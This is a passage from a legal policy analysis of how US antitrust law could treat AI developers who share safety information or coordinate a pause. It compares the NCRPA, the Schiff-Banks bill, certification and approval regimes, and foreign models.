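A coordinated pause tests any definition most severely, because it is the safety agreement that looks most like a cartel's. The most detailed design is Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme, which has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
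3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. The risk is low in the voluntary version because developers don't agree to pause, though they may face public pressure to do so.

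In the contract version, the developers agree to hire an outside tester, report failures to one another and pause until they reach the thresholds. Felstead thinks the risk is considerable, because a court could treat the contract as an output restriction.

In the shared-auditor version, the developers sign separate contracts with one auditor, and each promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might support an argument for the rule of reason. But if each developer signs because the others are signing, a court could still find an agreement among them. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded toy makers, one by one, to keep certain toys from discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers had gone along on condition that their competitors did too, and a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that they had agreed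 with one another. Developers would probably want the same assurance about their competitors before signing with the auditor.

In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause, and developers who merely obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The Schiff-Banks bill would make the biggest difference to the contract and shared-auditor versions. Its delay clause covers most of what the developers promise, but a ban on publishing related research seems to fall outside both clauses because it is neither an exchange of information nor a limit on AI itself. A failed test for help with biological weapons would qualify as a trigger, but a failed test for skill at manipulating voters probably wouldn't. The term "similar models" needs a definition. If it means models with the same dangerous capability, a pause might affect one product line, but if it means models of about the same size, the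 pause could stop most of the industry.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme is stricter than the bill in one respect, because developers must meet thresholds before they resume. The bill requires neither an end date nor a condition for ending a pause. A drafter could borrow this fifth step of the scheme and protect a pause only if the agreement states what would end it.

### Amending the NCRPA instead

Felstead's own proposal would fit pauses into an existing law, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993), or NCRPA. The NCRPA guarantees the rule of reason to companies that carry out a joint venture by contract. It defines joint ventures broadly, to include experiments, the study of "observable facts", the testing of prototypes, and the collection and exchange of research information. Two developers who together design a test for dangerous capabilities, or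 build a small model to try it on, would probably qualify.

A pause on the commercial models that companies build separately wouldn't qualify as a joint venture, because the act excludes several kinds of agreement from the definition. It excludes agreements that restrict how the parties market or provide their products, such as an agreement to delay a release. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict the parties' other research, or their production outside the venture, such as an agreement to halt training. The act could cover a pause on a model that the companies were building together.

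Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation efforts" that companies agree on through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or an unexpected capability, would start the pause. These conditions address some weaknesses of the bill, which sets no time limit and keeps the companies' notices secret. Felstead offers the idea as a starting point and does not specify how long a pause could last or who would review it.

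The larger difficulty is that an amended NCRPA would protect companies that agreed to a pause from the per se rule but not from *Professional Engineers*. The act requires courts to consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", and a court could decide that preventing an epidemic is not one of them. For the amendment to work, Congress would probably also have to let courts weigh reductions in specified risks. Judges would then have to compare those reductions with the harm to customers, which they have little experience doing.

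The act's provisions on standards bodies are slightly more promising. They exclude agreements to fix prices or divide markets from protection but don't mention limits on production. If an AI standards body recommended that developers not release models that fail a certain test, courts would therefore judge its conduct under the rule of reason. But a body qualifies only if it is open, balances different interests, allows appeals and works by consensus, and an authority run by three large developers might not meet these conditions. The protection also covers only the body itself, so developers who promised one another to follow its recommendation would not be protected.

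### A narrow precedent from television

Congress has protected joint guidelines before, in the Television Program Improvement Act of 1990. The law began after Senator Paul Simon of Illinois saw someone "being sawed in half by a chain saw" on television (Schlegel 1993, *The Television Violence Act of 1990*). Industry representatives told Simon that antitrust law prevented them from agreeing on standards for violence.

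The National Association of Broadcasters had a code that discouraged needless violence but also restricted advertising. The Justice Department challenged the advertising rules, arguing that they kept commercial time scarce and expensive. In 1982 a court held that one of them, a ban on advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than sixty seconds, was illegal per se. The association abandoned the code the next year. Drafters can learn from this that a legal challenge to a limit on output can also end the safety rules that accompany it.

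The House passed Simon's exemption by 399 votes to 18 in August 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989). A Senate amendment would have extended it to scenes that glorified drugs or were sexually explicit, but the final act covered only violence. It allowed people in the television industry only to discuss and agree on "voluntary guidelines" to reduce the harm from televised violence. According to FindLaw's *Television program improvement* (2024), the exemption lasted only three years and did not apply to anything that resulted in a boycott.

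The industry was slow to use it. ABC, CBS and NBC announced joint standards in December 1992, two years after the act took effect and after pressure from Simon. Schlegel thought the standards would achieve little because they didn't define violence and only the networks would apply them. The independent stations wrote guidelines in June 1993. Their association reported that all its members and 53 other stations had adopted the guidelines or had similar policies.

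Two weeks before the exemption expired, the association asked whether it could continue afterwards. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994) that it had no intention of suing, so the stations had probably needed reassurance more than an exemption. The department compared the guidelines to ordinary product standards, stressing that they were voluntary and that each station still chose its own programs.

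A similar clause for AI could let developers write common criteria for releasing a model, with each company free to ignore them. The clause would suit a standards body and carry little risk of hiding a cartel. But it would not protect a promise to follow the criteria. A developer that fears losing customers to a less careful rival needs that promise.

The table compares the 2015 act, the Schiff-Banks bill, the NCRPA and a clause for voluntary AI guidelines modeled on the television act. "Inside" means the definition covers the agreement if the companies meet the law's other conditions. Under the NCRPA, those companies would get only rule-of-reason review and, if they notified the government, a limit on damages.

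| Agreement | 2015 act | Schiff-Banks bill | NCRPA | Television-style clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of hacking or theft of model weights | Inside | Inside if it involves a listed risk | Edge: needs a joint research contract | Outside |
| Warning that a model can help make biological weapons | Probably outside; edge for a jailbreak | Inside | Edge: needs a joint research contract | Outside |
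| Sharing findings on bias or child safety | Outside, except for security flaws | Outside | Edge: needs a joint research contract | Outside |
| Testing each other's models | Edge: only for cybersecurity flaws | Inside for listed risks | Inside with a contract | Outside |
| Pooling computing power for safety work | Edge: only as help against a cyber threat | Inside for listed risks | Inside for joint research | Outside |
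| Setting common standards | Outside | Edge: inside if the standard delays or limits AI to reduce a listed risk | Inside for an open standards body, but not its members | Inside if voluntary |
| Jointly cutting off a suspected distiller | Outside | Edge: possibly a limit on "use" | Outside | Outside |
| Delaying a release | Outside | Inside for listed risks | Outside now; inside under Felstead's amendment | Edge: companies may recommend it but not promise it |
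| Pausing development | Outside | Inside for listed risks, except a ban on publishing research | Outside now; inside under Felstead's amendment | Edge: companies may recommend it but not promise it |

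## Choosing how strong the protection should be

Companies may be sued over an agreement even if a statute clearly covers it, so drafters have to decide how much protection the statute provides in a lawsuit. Developers who delayed a model together might get the case dismissed within months if the protection is strong. If it is weak, they might hand over years of emails, lose at trial, and benefit only by owing less.

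The table ranks six kinds of protection from strongest to weakest and shows what a private plaintiff can still make a company do. A statute can combine several of them.

| Protection | Produce documents | Stand trial | Pay | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exemption | Only if the parties dispute whether the statute covers the conduct | Rarely | No | No |
| Exemption the defendant must prove | Usually | Often, if its purpose is in dispute | Treble damages if the proof fails and the plaintiff wins | Only if the proof fails |
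| Presumption of legality | Usually | If the plaintiff has evidence against the presumption | Treble damages if it loses | If it loses |
| Guaranteed rule of reason | Yes | If the plaintiff has evidence of harm to competition | Treble damages if it loses | If it loses |
| Actual damages only | Yes | Yes | The proven loss, sometimes with interest | If it loses |
| Recovery of legal fees | Yes | Yes | Treble damages if it loses, but it may recover its fees if it wins | If it loses |

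A complete exemption ends a case quickly only if the judge can tell from the complaint that it applies. If a subscriber sues two developers for exchanging details of a jailbreak, and the statute exempts such exchanges, the judge can dismiss the case. If the statute exempts only exchanges with a good motive, the judge may need evidence first.

A presumption of legality would mainly help companies that would otherwise face the per se rule, unless Congress required unusually strong evidence to overcome it. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff already has to prove substantial harm to competition before the defendant has to justify anything, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The federal rules of evidence also let a plaintiff rebut most presumptions by producing some contrary evidence.

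Congress can also give different protection against different plaintiffs. According to Felstead, the Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft would have exempted information sharing but let the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions against anticompetitive conduct. This approach prevents customers from collecting treble damages, which company lawyers fear most, but it relies on the agencies to stop abuses, and they may not act.

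### How the NCRPA works

The NCRPA combines the three weakest protections in the table. It began as the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, when Congress was worried about foreign competition. According to a 1983 House report, the American share of the world's new technology had fallen from about 75 percent to about 50 percent in a decade. The 1984 act covered only joint research and development. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production and gave it its present name. Congress also found that companies might have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation, according to the U.S. Code. In 2004 Congress extended the act to organizations that develop technical standards.

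Most joint research and testing qualifies for reduced damages. A venture that makes a product qualifies only if its main factories are in the United States and the companies that control it are American or come from countries that treat American companies equally in such ventures.

The rule-of-reason guarantee is automatic. Courts must consider effects on research as well as on finished products, and can take worldwide capacity into account. Considering worldwide capacity could help American AI developers, because a venture among three of them looks less dominant if the court counts Chinese competitors.

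The fee rule is also automatic, according to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. A plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees, as in any antitrust case, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. A subscriber who brings a serious claim and loses would not have to pay the developers' legal fees.

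#### Reducing the damages

To get detrebling, the venture has to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The government then has 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register. Detrebling starts on publication, or after 30 days if the government publishes nothing. The venture has to notify the agencies again within 90 days of any change in its membership.

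The agencies don't approve the venture. A plaintiff can still sue and win, but recovers only the actual loss, legal costs and interest. The interest normally runs from the injury to the judgment, so in a long case the company pays somewhat more than the original loss.

The limit applies only if the plaintiff sues after the notification takes effect. The subscribers in *Buist* sued six days after Dario Amodei's essay appeared, so developers who notified the government that same day might still have been too late. A drafter who wants to use detrebling for AI agreements should have it take effect when the companies file their notification.

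#### What the act leaves out

The act excludes joint limits on releases and on research outside the venture, as well as agreements to divide a market. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs, sales or marketing unless the venture reasonably needs them. The parties may still restrict each other's outside research if this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information. For example, two developers that test each other's unreleased models could probably agree to keep the testers off competing projects for a few months.

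The act is a poor fit for informal exchanges between researchers. Felstead points out that its definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include cooperation without a contract, but the rule-of-reason guarantee protects only people "making or performing a contract". A researcher might find on a Saturday that one prompt gets three companies' models to explain how to make a toxin, and call people she knows at the other two companies. They have no contract, and the companies should fix the flaw before their lawyers could write one.

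If the guarantee covers only exchanges made under a contract, companies could partly solve the problem by signing a general agreement in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have one, and it might qualify as a contract to exchange research information. But a member that called a startup outside the agreement would lose the guarantee for that call. A drafter could instead protect the exchange itself without requiring a contract, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does.

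### Whether the NCRPA increased joint research

Few ventures now file. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024* lists 9 initial filings for joint research in fiscal year 2023 and 15 in 2024. The department's earlier figures begin in 1985, with 31 filings. Filings reached a 1990s peak of 109 in 1995, then fell to 38 by 1998. They jumped to 252 in 2004, when standards organizations became eligible, but were down to 19 in 2006.

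*An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity* (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001) tried to explain the rise and fall in filings using monthly figures from 1985 to 1998. It found that companies filed more often when America's trade balance in advanced technology was worse, perhaps because foreign competition pushed domestic rivals to work together.

Link and colleagues also tested whether the pattern changed and found a shift in December 1991, nine months after a federal program made its first grants for industrial research. They found no shift when Congress broadened the act in 1993. They think the grants encouraged joint ventures. The program's budget later fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998, while filings also fell.

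This is weak evidence about the act. The figures start when the act does, so they can't show whether companies did less joint research before it. They also count filings rather than research, and a venture that never files still gets the rule of reason. Link and colleagues conclude that the act gives companies a favorable setting for joint research, but nobody has shown that it increased such research.

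Filing requires little more than a letter and a draft notice, so the low number of filings suggests that companies don't value detrebling much for ordinary research. They may think a lawsuit under the rule of reason is unlikely, or they may dislike the publicity. Detrebling could matter more to developers planning a coordinated pause, who have more reason to expect a lawsuit.

### The bill's affirmative defense

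The Schiff-Banks bill offers more protection than the NCRPA does, but only if a company proves its good faith and security purpose by a "preponderance of the evidence". This means persuading the jury that its account is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company loses the exemption.

Without the safe harbor's protection, a developer faces ordinary antitrust liability, including treble damages. The plaintiff still has to prove a violation, which would be difficult if the developers only exchanged warnings about jailbreaks. If they delayed a model and the court applied the per se rule, the plaintiff would have much less to prove.

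The bill applies this burden in "any action or proceeding" under the antitrust laws, which apparently includes criminal trials. An executive prosecuted over a delay might have to prove good faith to use the exemption, although prosecutors would still have to prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Justice Department seems unlikely to prosecute over a delay that companies disclosed to it in advance, but the executive's lawyer would probably want the bill to rule out prosecution.

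#### Why the defense may not end a case early

Companies that are sued usually start by asking the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and ordinarily accepts an affirmative defense only if the complaint itself shows that it applies. A defense that depends on good faith will therefore usually fail at this stage, because a plaintiff is unlikely to write that the defendants acted in good faith. The companies can still argue, as in *Twombly*, that the complaint doesn't plausibly describe an agreement, but that argument will be difficult if they have announced a joint delay.

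The next stage is discovery, in which each side obtains documents and questions witnesses. Suppose the plaintiffs find a message from a product manager welcoming a six-month pause because it "gives us time to catch up". The company would reply that it knew about this advantage but paused for other reasons. A judge can decide a case without a trial only if reasonable jurors couldn't disagree about the important facts, and they can disagree about a motive. The judge might therefore leave the question to a jury, years after the pause ended.

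The bill also leaves unclear how a company can prove that it gave the required notice. Under the U.S. Senate text, information in the notice may be used "solely" for the section on injunctions sought by the Attorney General. But a company defending itself against subscribers has to show that it sent the notice before the delay began. The bill should expressly allow companies to use the fact that they gave notice as evidence, as the NCRPA does for its filings.

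#### Whether the burden is worth it

The best argument for the burden is that the companies know why they acted and their customers don't. If a well-written notice were enough to end a lawsuit, a cartel could write one, and no plaintiff would see the emails that contradicted it. Executives who expect plaintiffs to read their emails have a reason to keep commercial goals out of a safety agreement. Private suits are also a check when officials don't act, as when buyers, rather than the Agriculture Department, sued the potato growers and egg producers.

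The burden also leaves much of the uncertainty that the bill is meant to remove. A lawyer who now warns that a court might find a delay illegal would instead warn that a jury might doubt the company's motives. The company might settle even a weak claim to avoid the expense of discovery, a danger the Supreme Court recognized in *Twombly*.

The burden seems reasonable for delays, which can do customers a lot of harm, but too heavy for information sharing. The 2015 cybersecurity sharing act doesn't make its antitrust exemption an affirmative defense, and a separate section on liability for sharing threat information requires courts to dismiss covered suits "promptly". For AI warnings, Congress could also borrow from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which requires investors who sue for fraud to state facts that strongly suggest the defendant had a guilty state of mind. It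 also generally stops discovery while the judge decides whether they have done so. A similar rule would protect most researchers who report a flaw, but would let a suit continue if the plaintiff had specific evidence that the warning was a cover for price fixing.

For delays, the drafter could keep the burden of proof on the company but reduce the penalty for narrowly failing to meet it. At present, a company that proves its purpose pays nothing, while one that narrowly fails could owe three times its customers' losses. The bill could limit that liability to actual damages if the company gave notice and did only what the notice described. Treble damages exist partly because secret cartels often escape detection, and that reason is weaker when companies have disclosed their agreement. It is weakest if customers can also learn about the agreement, as they can from the notices published under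 the NCRPA.

### State law and private lawsuits

A federal exemption is of limited use if a plaintiff can bring the same claim under state law. The NCRPA addresses this by extending its rule of reason, limit on damages and fee rule to state laws "similar to the antitrust laws". The limit on damages also applies when a state attorney general sues on behalf of residents. The NCRPA therefore reduces the risk from private and state suits but does not bar them.

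The 2015 cybersecurity sharing act blocks private antitrust suits over covered conduct, but it applies to state antitrust law only to the extent that law is "consistent" with federal law. The Schiff-Banks bill borrows this definition and adds that laws "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict". The bill also preserves private suits over any violation that the exemption doesn't cover.

The word "consistent" could cause disputes because many states let more people sue than federal law does. Since *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), federal law has generally allowed only direct buyers to recover damages, while California and many other states also allow claims by people who bought through somebody else. For example, a small business that gets an AI model through a software reseller might sue developers in California over a delay. The developers would argue that the exemption applies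 because state and federal law forbid the same conduct and are therefore consistent. The business would argue that its right to sue makes the state law different. The developers' reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the sponsors could settle the question by using the NCRPA's wording.

Plaintiffs might also sue under state laws against unfair business practices, which are not strictly antitrust laws. If Congress wants to block those claims when they challenge the same agreement, it should name them in the statute. It should not block claims about other conduct, such as a developer lying to customers about a model's release date.

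### What a six-month delay could cost

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of protection matters. Three developers agree to hold back their next models for six months. Together they have 10 million American subscribers, and the new models would have made each subscription worth $2 more a month without a price increase. Each subscriber therefore loses $12, for a total of $120 million. Treble damages would be $360 million.

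The chance of losing is harder to estimate, and the table's figures for it are assumptions. Without protection, the companies have a 30 percent chance of losing, which falls to 20 percent if Congress guarantees the rule of reason. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, they fail to prove their purpose one time in three, which reduces the 30 percent chance to 10 percent. Even with a complete exemption, there is a 1 percent chance that a court reads the statute too narrowly to cover the delay. The expected payment is the amount the companies would owe multiplied by the chance of losing. It leaves out interest and legal fees.

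| Protection | Payment if they lose | Chance of losing | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $360 million | 30% | $108 million |
| Guaranteed rule of reason | $360 million | 20% | $72 million |
| Rule of reason and actual damages | $120 million | 20% | $24 million |
| Schiff-Banks affirmative defense | $360 million | 10% | $36 million |
| Complete exemption | $360 million | 1% | $3.6 million |

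With no protection, a company's lawyer would probably advise against the delay. Guaranteeing rule-of-reason review might not change that advice, because the companies could still owe $360 million. If Congress also limited them to actual damages, the lawyer could tell the board that the worst result was about $120 million plus interest and fees, and the board might accept that risk if the danger were serious. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the lawyer might approve the delay if the companies had strong test results and kept their sales staff out of the discussions. With a complete exemption, the lawyer would mainly check that the agreement fitted the statute's definitions.

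On these assumptions, the rule of reason with actual damages costs the companies less on average than the bill does, although the bill gives them a better chance of paying nothing. The bill is cheaper on average only if they are at least 78 percent sure of proving their purpose. But this comparison may understate the expected cost under the rule of reason. *Professional Engineers* prevents companies from defending a delay by arguing that it protects the public, so their chance of losing might stay at 30 percent. The expected payment would then be $36 million, the same as under the bill.

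The loss per subscriber is the weakest assumption. If the plaintiffs could prove only 20 cents a month, every payment in the table would fall by nine-tenths, but legal costs wouldn't fall nearly as much. If the companies spent $20 million defending the case through trial, they would bear that cost even if they won, unless the statute let them recover it. For a small claim, an early dismissal could therefore save them more than detrebling would.

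The amounts in the table are for all three companies together, but a court can make any one of them pay the whole sum. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company in that position can't make the others contribute. Suppose the smallest developer has 5 percent of the subscribers. Its own customers would have lost $6 million, but it could owe the full $360 million, less anything the other two had paid to settle. Under the bill, each company also has to prove its own good faith, so the smallest developer could lose the exemption because of its emails while the others kept theirs.

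Its lawyer might reasonably refuse to sign even if the chance of losing was only 10 percent. Congress could fix this by making each company liable only for actual damages on its own sales, as it did in 2004 for companies that report a cartel to the Justice Department under its leniency program and then help the victims who sue. Under that limit, the smallest developer would owe at most $6 million, plus interest and fees.

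## Choosing between notice, certification and approval

However strong the protection, a drafter must decide whether anyone in government examines an agreement before the companies act on it. The 2015 cybersecurity sharing act requires no filing. The Schiff-Banks bill requires notice before a delay. Other laws offer a certificate confirming that a plan does no serious harm to competition. The strictest procedure is approval, in which an official can allow an agreement that harms competition if its benefits outweigh the harm, and usually attaches conditions.

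| Procedure | Speed | Certainty for the companies | Cost to government | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filing | Immediate | Depends on how clear the statute is, since a court decides only after someone sues | Almost none | High: officials may never hear of the agreement |
| Notice before acting | As long as it takes to write the notice | Much the same as with no filing | Low, unless officials investigate | High if nobody has to read the notices |
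| Certificate on request | One to three months | High for the conduct described | Moderate | Low if applicants tell the truth |
| Approval with conditions | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | High while the companies keep to the conditions | Highest | Low for companies, but officials can misuse the power |

The case against requiring approval for information sharing is fairly clear. A researcher who finds a jailbreak should be able to call a rival the same day, and an agency that had to approve every such call would soon have a backlog of harmless requests. The case for approval is stronger for agreements to delay a release, because they can harm customers much more and companies make fewer of them.

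### What an official can do with a notice

Suppose three developers agree to stop training a certain kind of model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. Under the U.S. Senate text, they must first tell the head of the Antitrust Division in writing which risk they are responding to and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't expressly require test results, a copy of the agreement or an end date. It also has no waiting period, so the developers could stop training as soon as they send the notice.

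The head of the division can read the notice, ask the developers questions and recommend a lawsuit. But the bill gives the division no power to reject the notice, shorten the pause, attach conditions or make the developers wait. The division doesn't have to reply, and its silence does not count as approval. If a subscriber sues, the developers still have to prove their good faith.

The division may use the notice only to seek an injunction, so prosecutors probably can't build a criminal case on it, which should encourage companies to be frank. But the limit also makes it doubtful whether the division could consult experts elsewhere in government about the notice before deciding to consider a lawsuit.

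To get an injunction, the Attorney General must first show that the pause violates the antitrust laws. The companies then lose the exemption only if they can't prove their purpose or if the pause is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

A pause could increase risk. Anthropic has warned, in an essay that Felstead discusses, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Delaying a model might also prevent hospitals from using it to find flaws in their software before criminals do. But the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that these harms outweighed the benefits of the pause, and the developers would hold most of the evidence.

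Neither ground covers a pause that is sincere but excessive. If the three developers paused for two years over a flaw they could fix in two months, and honestly believed the extra time made the world slightly safer, the Attorney General probably couldn't end the pause, however much it harmed customers. The FTC couldn't step in either, because the bill lets only the Attorney General challenge a pause that otherwise qualifies.

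An injunction is also too slow for many of the delays it is meant to control. A two-week delay would normally be over before the government had gathered evidence and a judge had heard both sides. If the companies had proved their purpose, their customers couldn't recover damages afterwards, even if the delay had made everyone less safe.

The article in Just Security argues that the notice, the injunction and the burden of proof together make abuse "highly unlikely". That claim seems too confident when applied to delays. The notice has some value, because companies that must state their reason in advance can't invent a better one after someone sues. But the bill relies on an official to spot an abusive delay and doesn't require anyone to check for one.

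A waiting period of ten business days would give the Antitrust Division time to question the developers before a long pause began. Companies planning a large merger must similarly notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can merge, although the agencies can still sue later. Each AI developer could still hold back its own model during the ten days, since it doesn't need anyone's agreement to do that.

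### Certificates for exporters

The main American example of certification is the *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (U.S. Congress, 1982), which was meant to help small companies export together. A group of exporters applies to the Secretary of Commerce for a certificate of review and describes what it wants to do. The secretary must publish a notice of the application within ten days and decide within 90. The secretary can issue the certificate only if the Attorney General agrees. Applicants can ask for a faster decision, but they can't get a certificate until 30 days after the notice appears.

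The applicants must show that their plan will not substantially reduce competition in the United States, unreasonably affect American prices or involve unfair methods against competing exporters. They must also show that the goods are unlikely to return to the American market.

In return, the certificate blocks criminal cases and most civil suits under federal and state antitrust law. Anyone injured by the conduct can still sue for an injunction and actual damages, but the court presumes that the conduct meets the act's standards, and the plaintiff has to prove otherwise. If the exporters win, the plaintiff pays their legal fees. This favors defendants much more than the NCRPA's fee rule does.

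The government can also revoke or narrow a certificate. If either department suspects that the exporters no longer meet the standards, the secretary asks them for information and can then act after giving 30 days' written notice. Conduct that complied with the certificate while it was in force stays protected unless the exporters obtained the certificate by fraud, which makes it void from the start.

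In *Testimony of John J. Sullivan* (2005), the Commerce Department's then general counsel told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that certificates covered about 5,000 companies. The number of certificates issued must be far smaller, because one certificate can cover a whole trade association. The program had a staff of three part-time professionals and one full-time administrator, with help from the department's lawyers. It still charges no fee, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*. Companies still use it, and PolicyRisk's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales* covers an application from 2025.

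Sullivan also said that in 23 years no court had found that certified conduct broke American antitrust law. This good record is unsurprising, because the departments certify only exports that do little harm to competition at home. It is unclear whether the certificates increased exports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates* shows that certified companies exported between $10 billion and $14 billion a year from 2001 to 2004, but the department said it was "virtually impossible" to work out how much they would have exported without certificates.

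A coordinated pause would fail the 1982 act's first standard, because it deliberately restrains trade within the United States. Joint testing of unreleased models would suit certification much better, because companies plan it in advance and it probably does little harm to competition. A certificate would also limit private lawsuits, which a business review letter can't do.

AI developers would also benefit from the act's rule on refusals. If the secretary refuses a certificate, nobody can use the refusal or the reasons for it as evidence in an antitrust case. Without such a rule, a cautious lawyer might advise against applying. The plaintiffs in *Buist* cite the companies' request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

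### The pandemic exemption

In 2006 Congress created an approval procedure for companies that develop vaccines, drugs and other products to counter pandemics or biological attacks. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination*, and they involve officials from the start:

1. The Secretary of Health and Human Services calls a meeting of the companies and chairs it. The Justice Department, the FTC and the Department of Homeland Security can attend, and the secretary keeps a full transcript.
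2. If the companies reach a written agreement, the secretary sends it to the Attorney General and the chairman of the FTC, with an explanation of why these particular companies need to cooperate.
3. The Attorney General consults the chairman and decides within 15 business days, or 25 if the case needs more time.
4. An approved agreement is exempt from federal and similar state antitrust laws for three years. The Attorney General then renews the exemption unless there is reason not to.

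Companies can attend the meeting without breaking the law, but any agreement they reach there is unprotected until the Attorney General approves it. The Attorney General can exempt an agreement only if any substantial harm to competition is "reasonably necessary" to make the product available. Under an equivalent test for AI, a two-year pause would fail if the problem took only two months to fix.

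Under the procedure, companies also can't restrict production or divide a market unless the approval expressly allows it, and they can't agree on the product's price at all. An AI statute could use the same structure, so that developers could delay only the models named in their approval.

The Attorney General's review also counts as an antitrust investigation, so the Justice Department can demand documents from the companies. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, a notice does not give the department that power.

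It is not clear that any company has ever used the exemption. COVID-19 was the obvious occasion to use it, and in its *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* the U.S. Department of Justice offered to help the health department implement the pandemic act. But in May 2020 officials used a provision of the Defense Production Act to negotiate a five-year agreement with industry on medical supplies and vaccines, according to Health Law Daily's *Officials Invoking Provision Of Defense Production Act To Shield Companies* (2020). The government had used that provision only twice before. The Petrie-Flom Center's (2021) article on how the executive branch could protect vaccine collaboration concentrated on the Defense Production Act and on agency reviews of proposed conduct, which the agencies had sped up for the pandemic.

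No agreement approved under the 2006 procedure seems to have become public. This may be because companies can request a meeting but can't call one, so nothing happens unless the health secretary chooses to act. An AI statute should let developers apply directly. The exemption under the 2006 procedure is still available, since PolicyRisk's *Collaboration and coordination* gives its expiry date as 31 December 2026.

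The Defense Production Act might itself be useful for AI. Its section 708 lets the president consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that support national defense, and gives the companies a defense against antitrust claims. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends studying this procedure, along with Australian and European ones. A pause to keep a cyber weapon out of foreign hands might qualify. But the 2020 agreement took from May to August to complete, even during a pandemic.

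### Australia: weighing public benefits

Australia gives officials more power than the United States does to approve restrictive agreements. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can authorize an agreement between competitors, including one to limit output, if it is satisfied that the public benefit would outweigh the harm.

Public health and safety count as benefits, so Australian companies don't face the problem that *Professional Engineers* creates for American ones. For many years, the commission let makers of infant formula agree not to advertise it to the public, because the restriction supported breastfeeding. In 2025 it refused to renew the authorization because it was no longer convinced that the benefits outweighed the harm. It is useful for a regulator to be able to authorize an agreement and later refuse to renew it, since a pause that seems justified at first may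 stop being justified within months.

The commission normally has six months to decide. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the authorization as granted, except for mergers. The commission publishes the application, invites comments and usually issues a draft decision. It can set conditions and an end date, and it can revoke an authorization if circumstances change or the applicant misled it. A specialist tribunal can review its decisions.

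Six months would be far too long to wait if an AI model were dangerous, but the commission can also grant interim authorization while it considers an application. In March 2020, within days of receiving applications, it let banks coordinate relief for small businesses and supermarkets coordinate to keep their shelves stocked, though it did not allow the supermarkets to agree on retail prices. Interim authorization would suit a coordinated pause well, because developers could stop work at once with temporary protection while officials decided whether the pause should continue.

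### Why Europe gave up advance notification

Requiring approval can overwhelm the agency responsible, as happened at the European Commission. Under rules adopted in 1962, companies that wanted an exemption for a restrictive agreement had to notify the Commission, and only the Commission could grant one. By 1967 it had more than 37,000 cases waiting. It exempted whole categories of agreement to reduce the backlog and closed many other cases with informal "comfort letters", which did not bind the courts.

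The European Union abandoned its notification system on 1 May 2004. According to the new regulation, handling notifications kept the Commission from pursuing the most serious violations, filing was expensive for companies, and national courts and authorities had more difficulty applying the law because only the Commission could grant exemptions. Companies now judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption, and they take the risk that an authority or court will later disagree.

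Of these reasons, caseload is the least relevant to AI. Europe's system covered the whole economy, while only a handful of frontier developers could agree to a pause that mattered. Even one notice a month would be manageable.

The Commission reported in 1999 that in 35 years it had banned only nine notified agreements about which nobody had complained. Companies don't usually notify the authorities of agreements they want to hide. A filing requirement for AI would also have this weakness, so it would catch badly designed pauses more often than secret price fixing, which investigators would have to find in other ways.

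Self-assessment would also be riskier for American developers than it is for European companies. A developer that wrongly judged its agreement lawful could face a nationwide class action for treble damages, which European law does not provide. Even European companies have occasionally needed more than self-assessment. In April 2020, the European Commission issued a comfort letter so that makers of generic medicines could coordinate supplies for COVID-19 patients.

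### Who should judge the risk

An approval procedure needs someone who can tell whether a pause is necessary. The Antitrust Division has lawyers and economists who can estimate how much a delay will harm customers, but they are not equipped to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more contagious. As Felstead notes, Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

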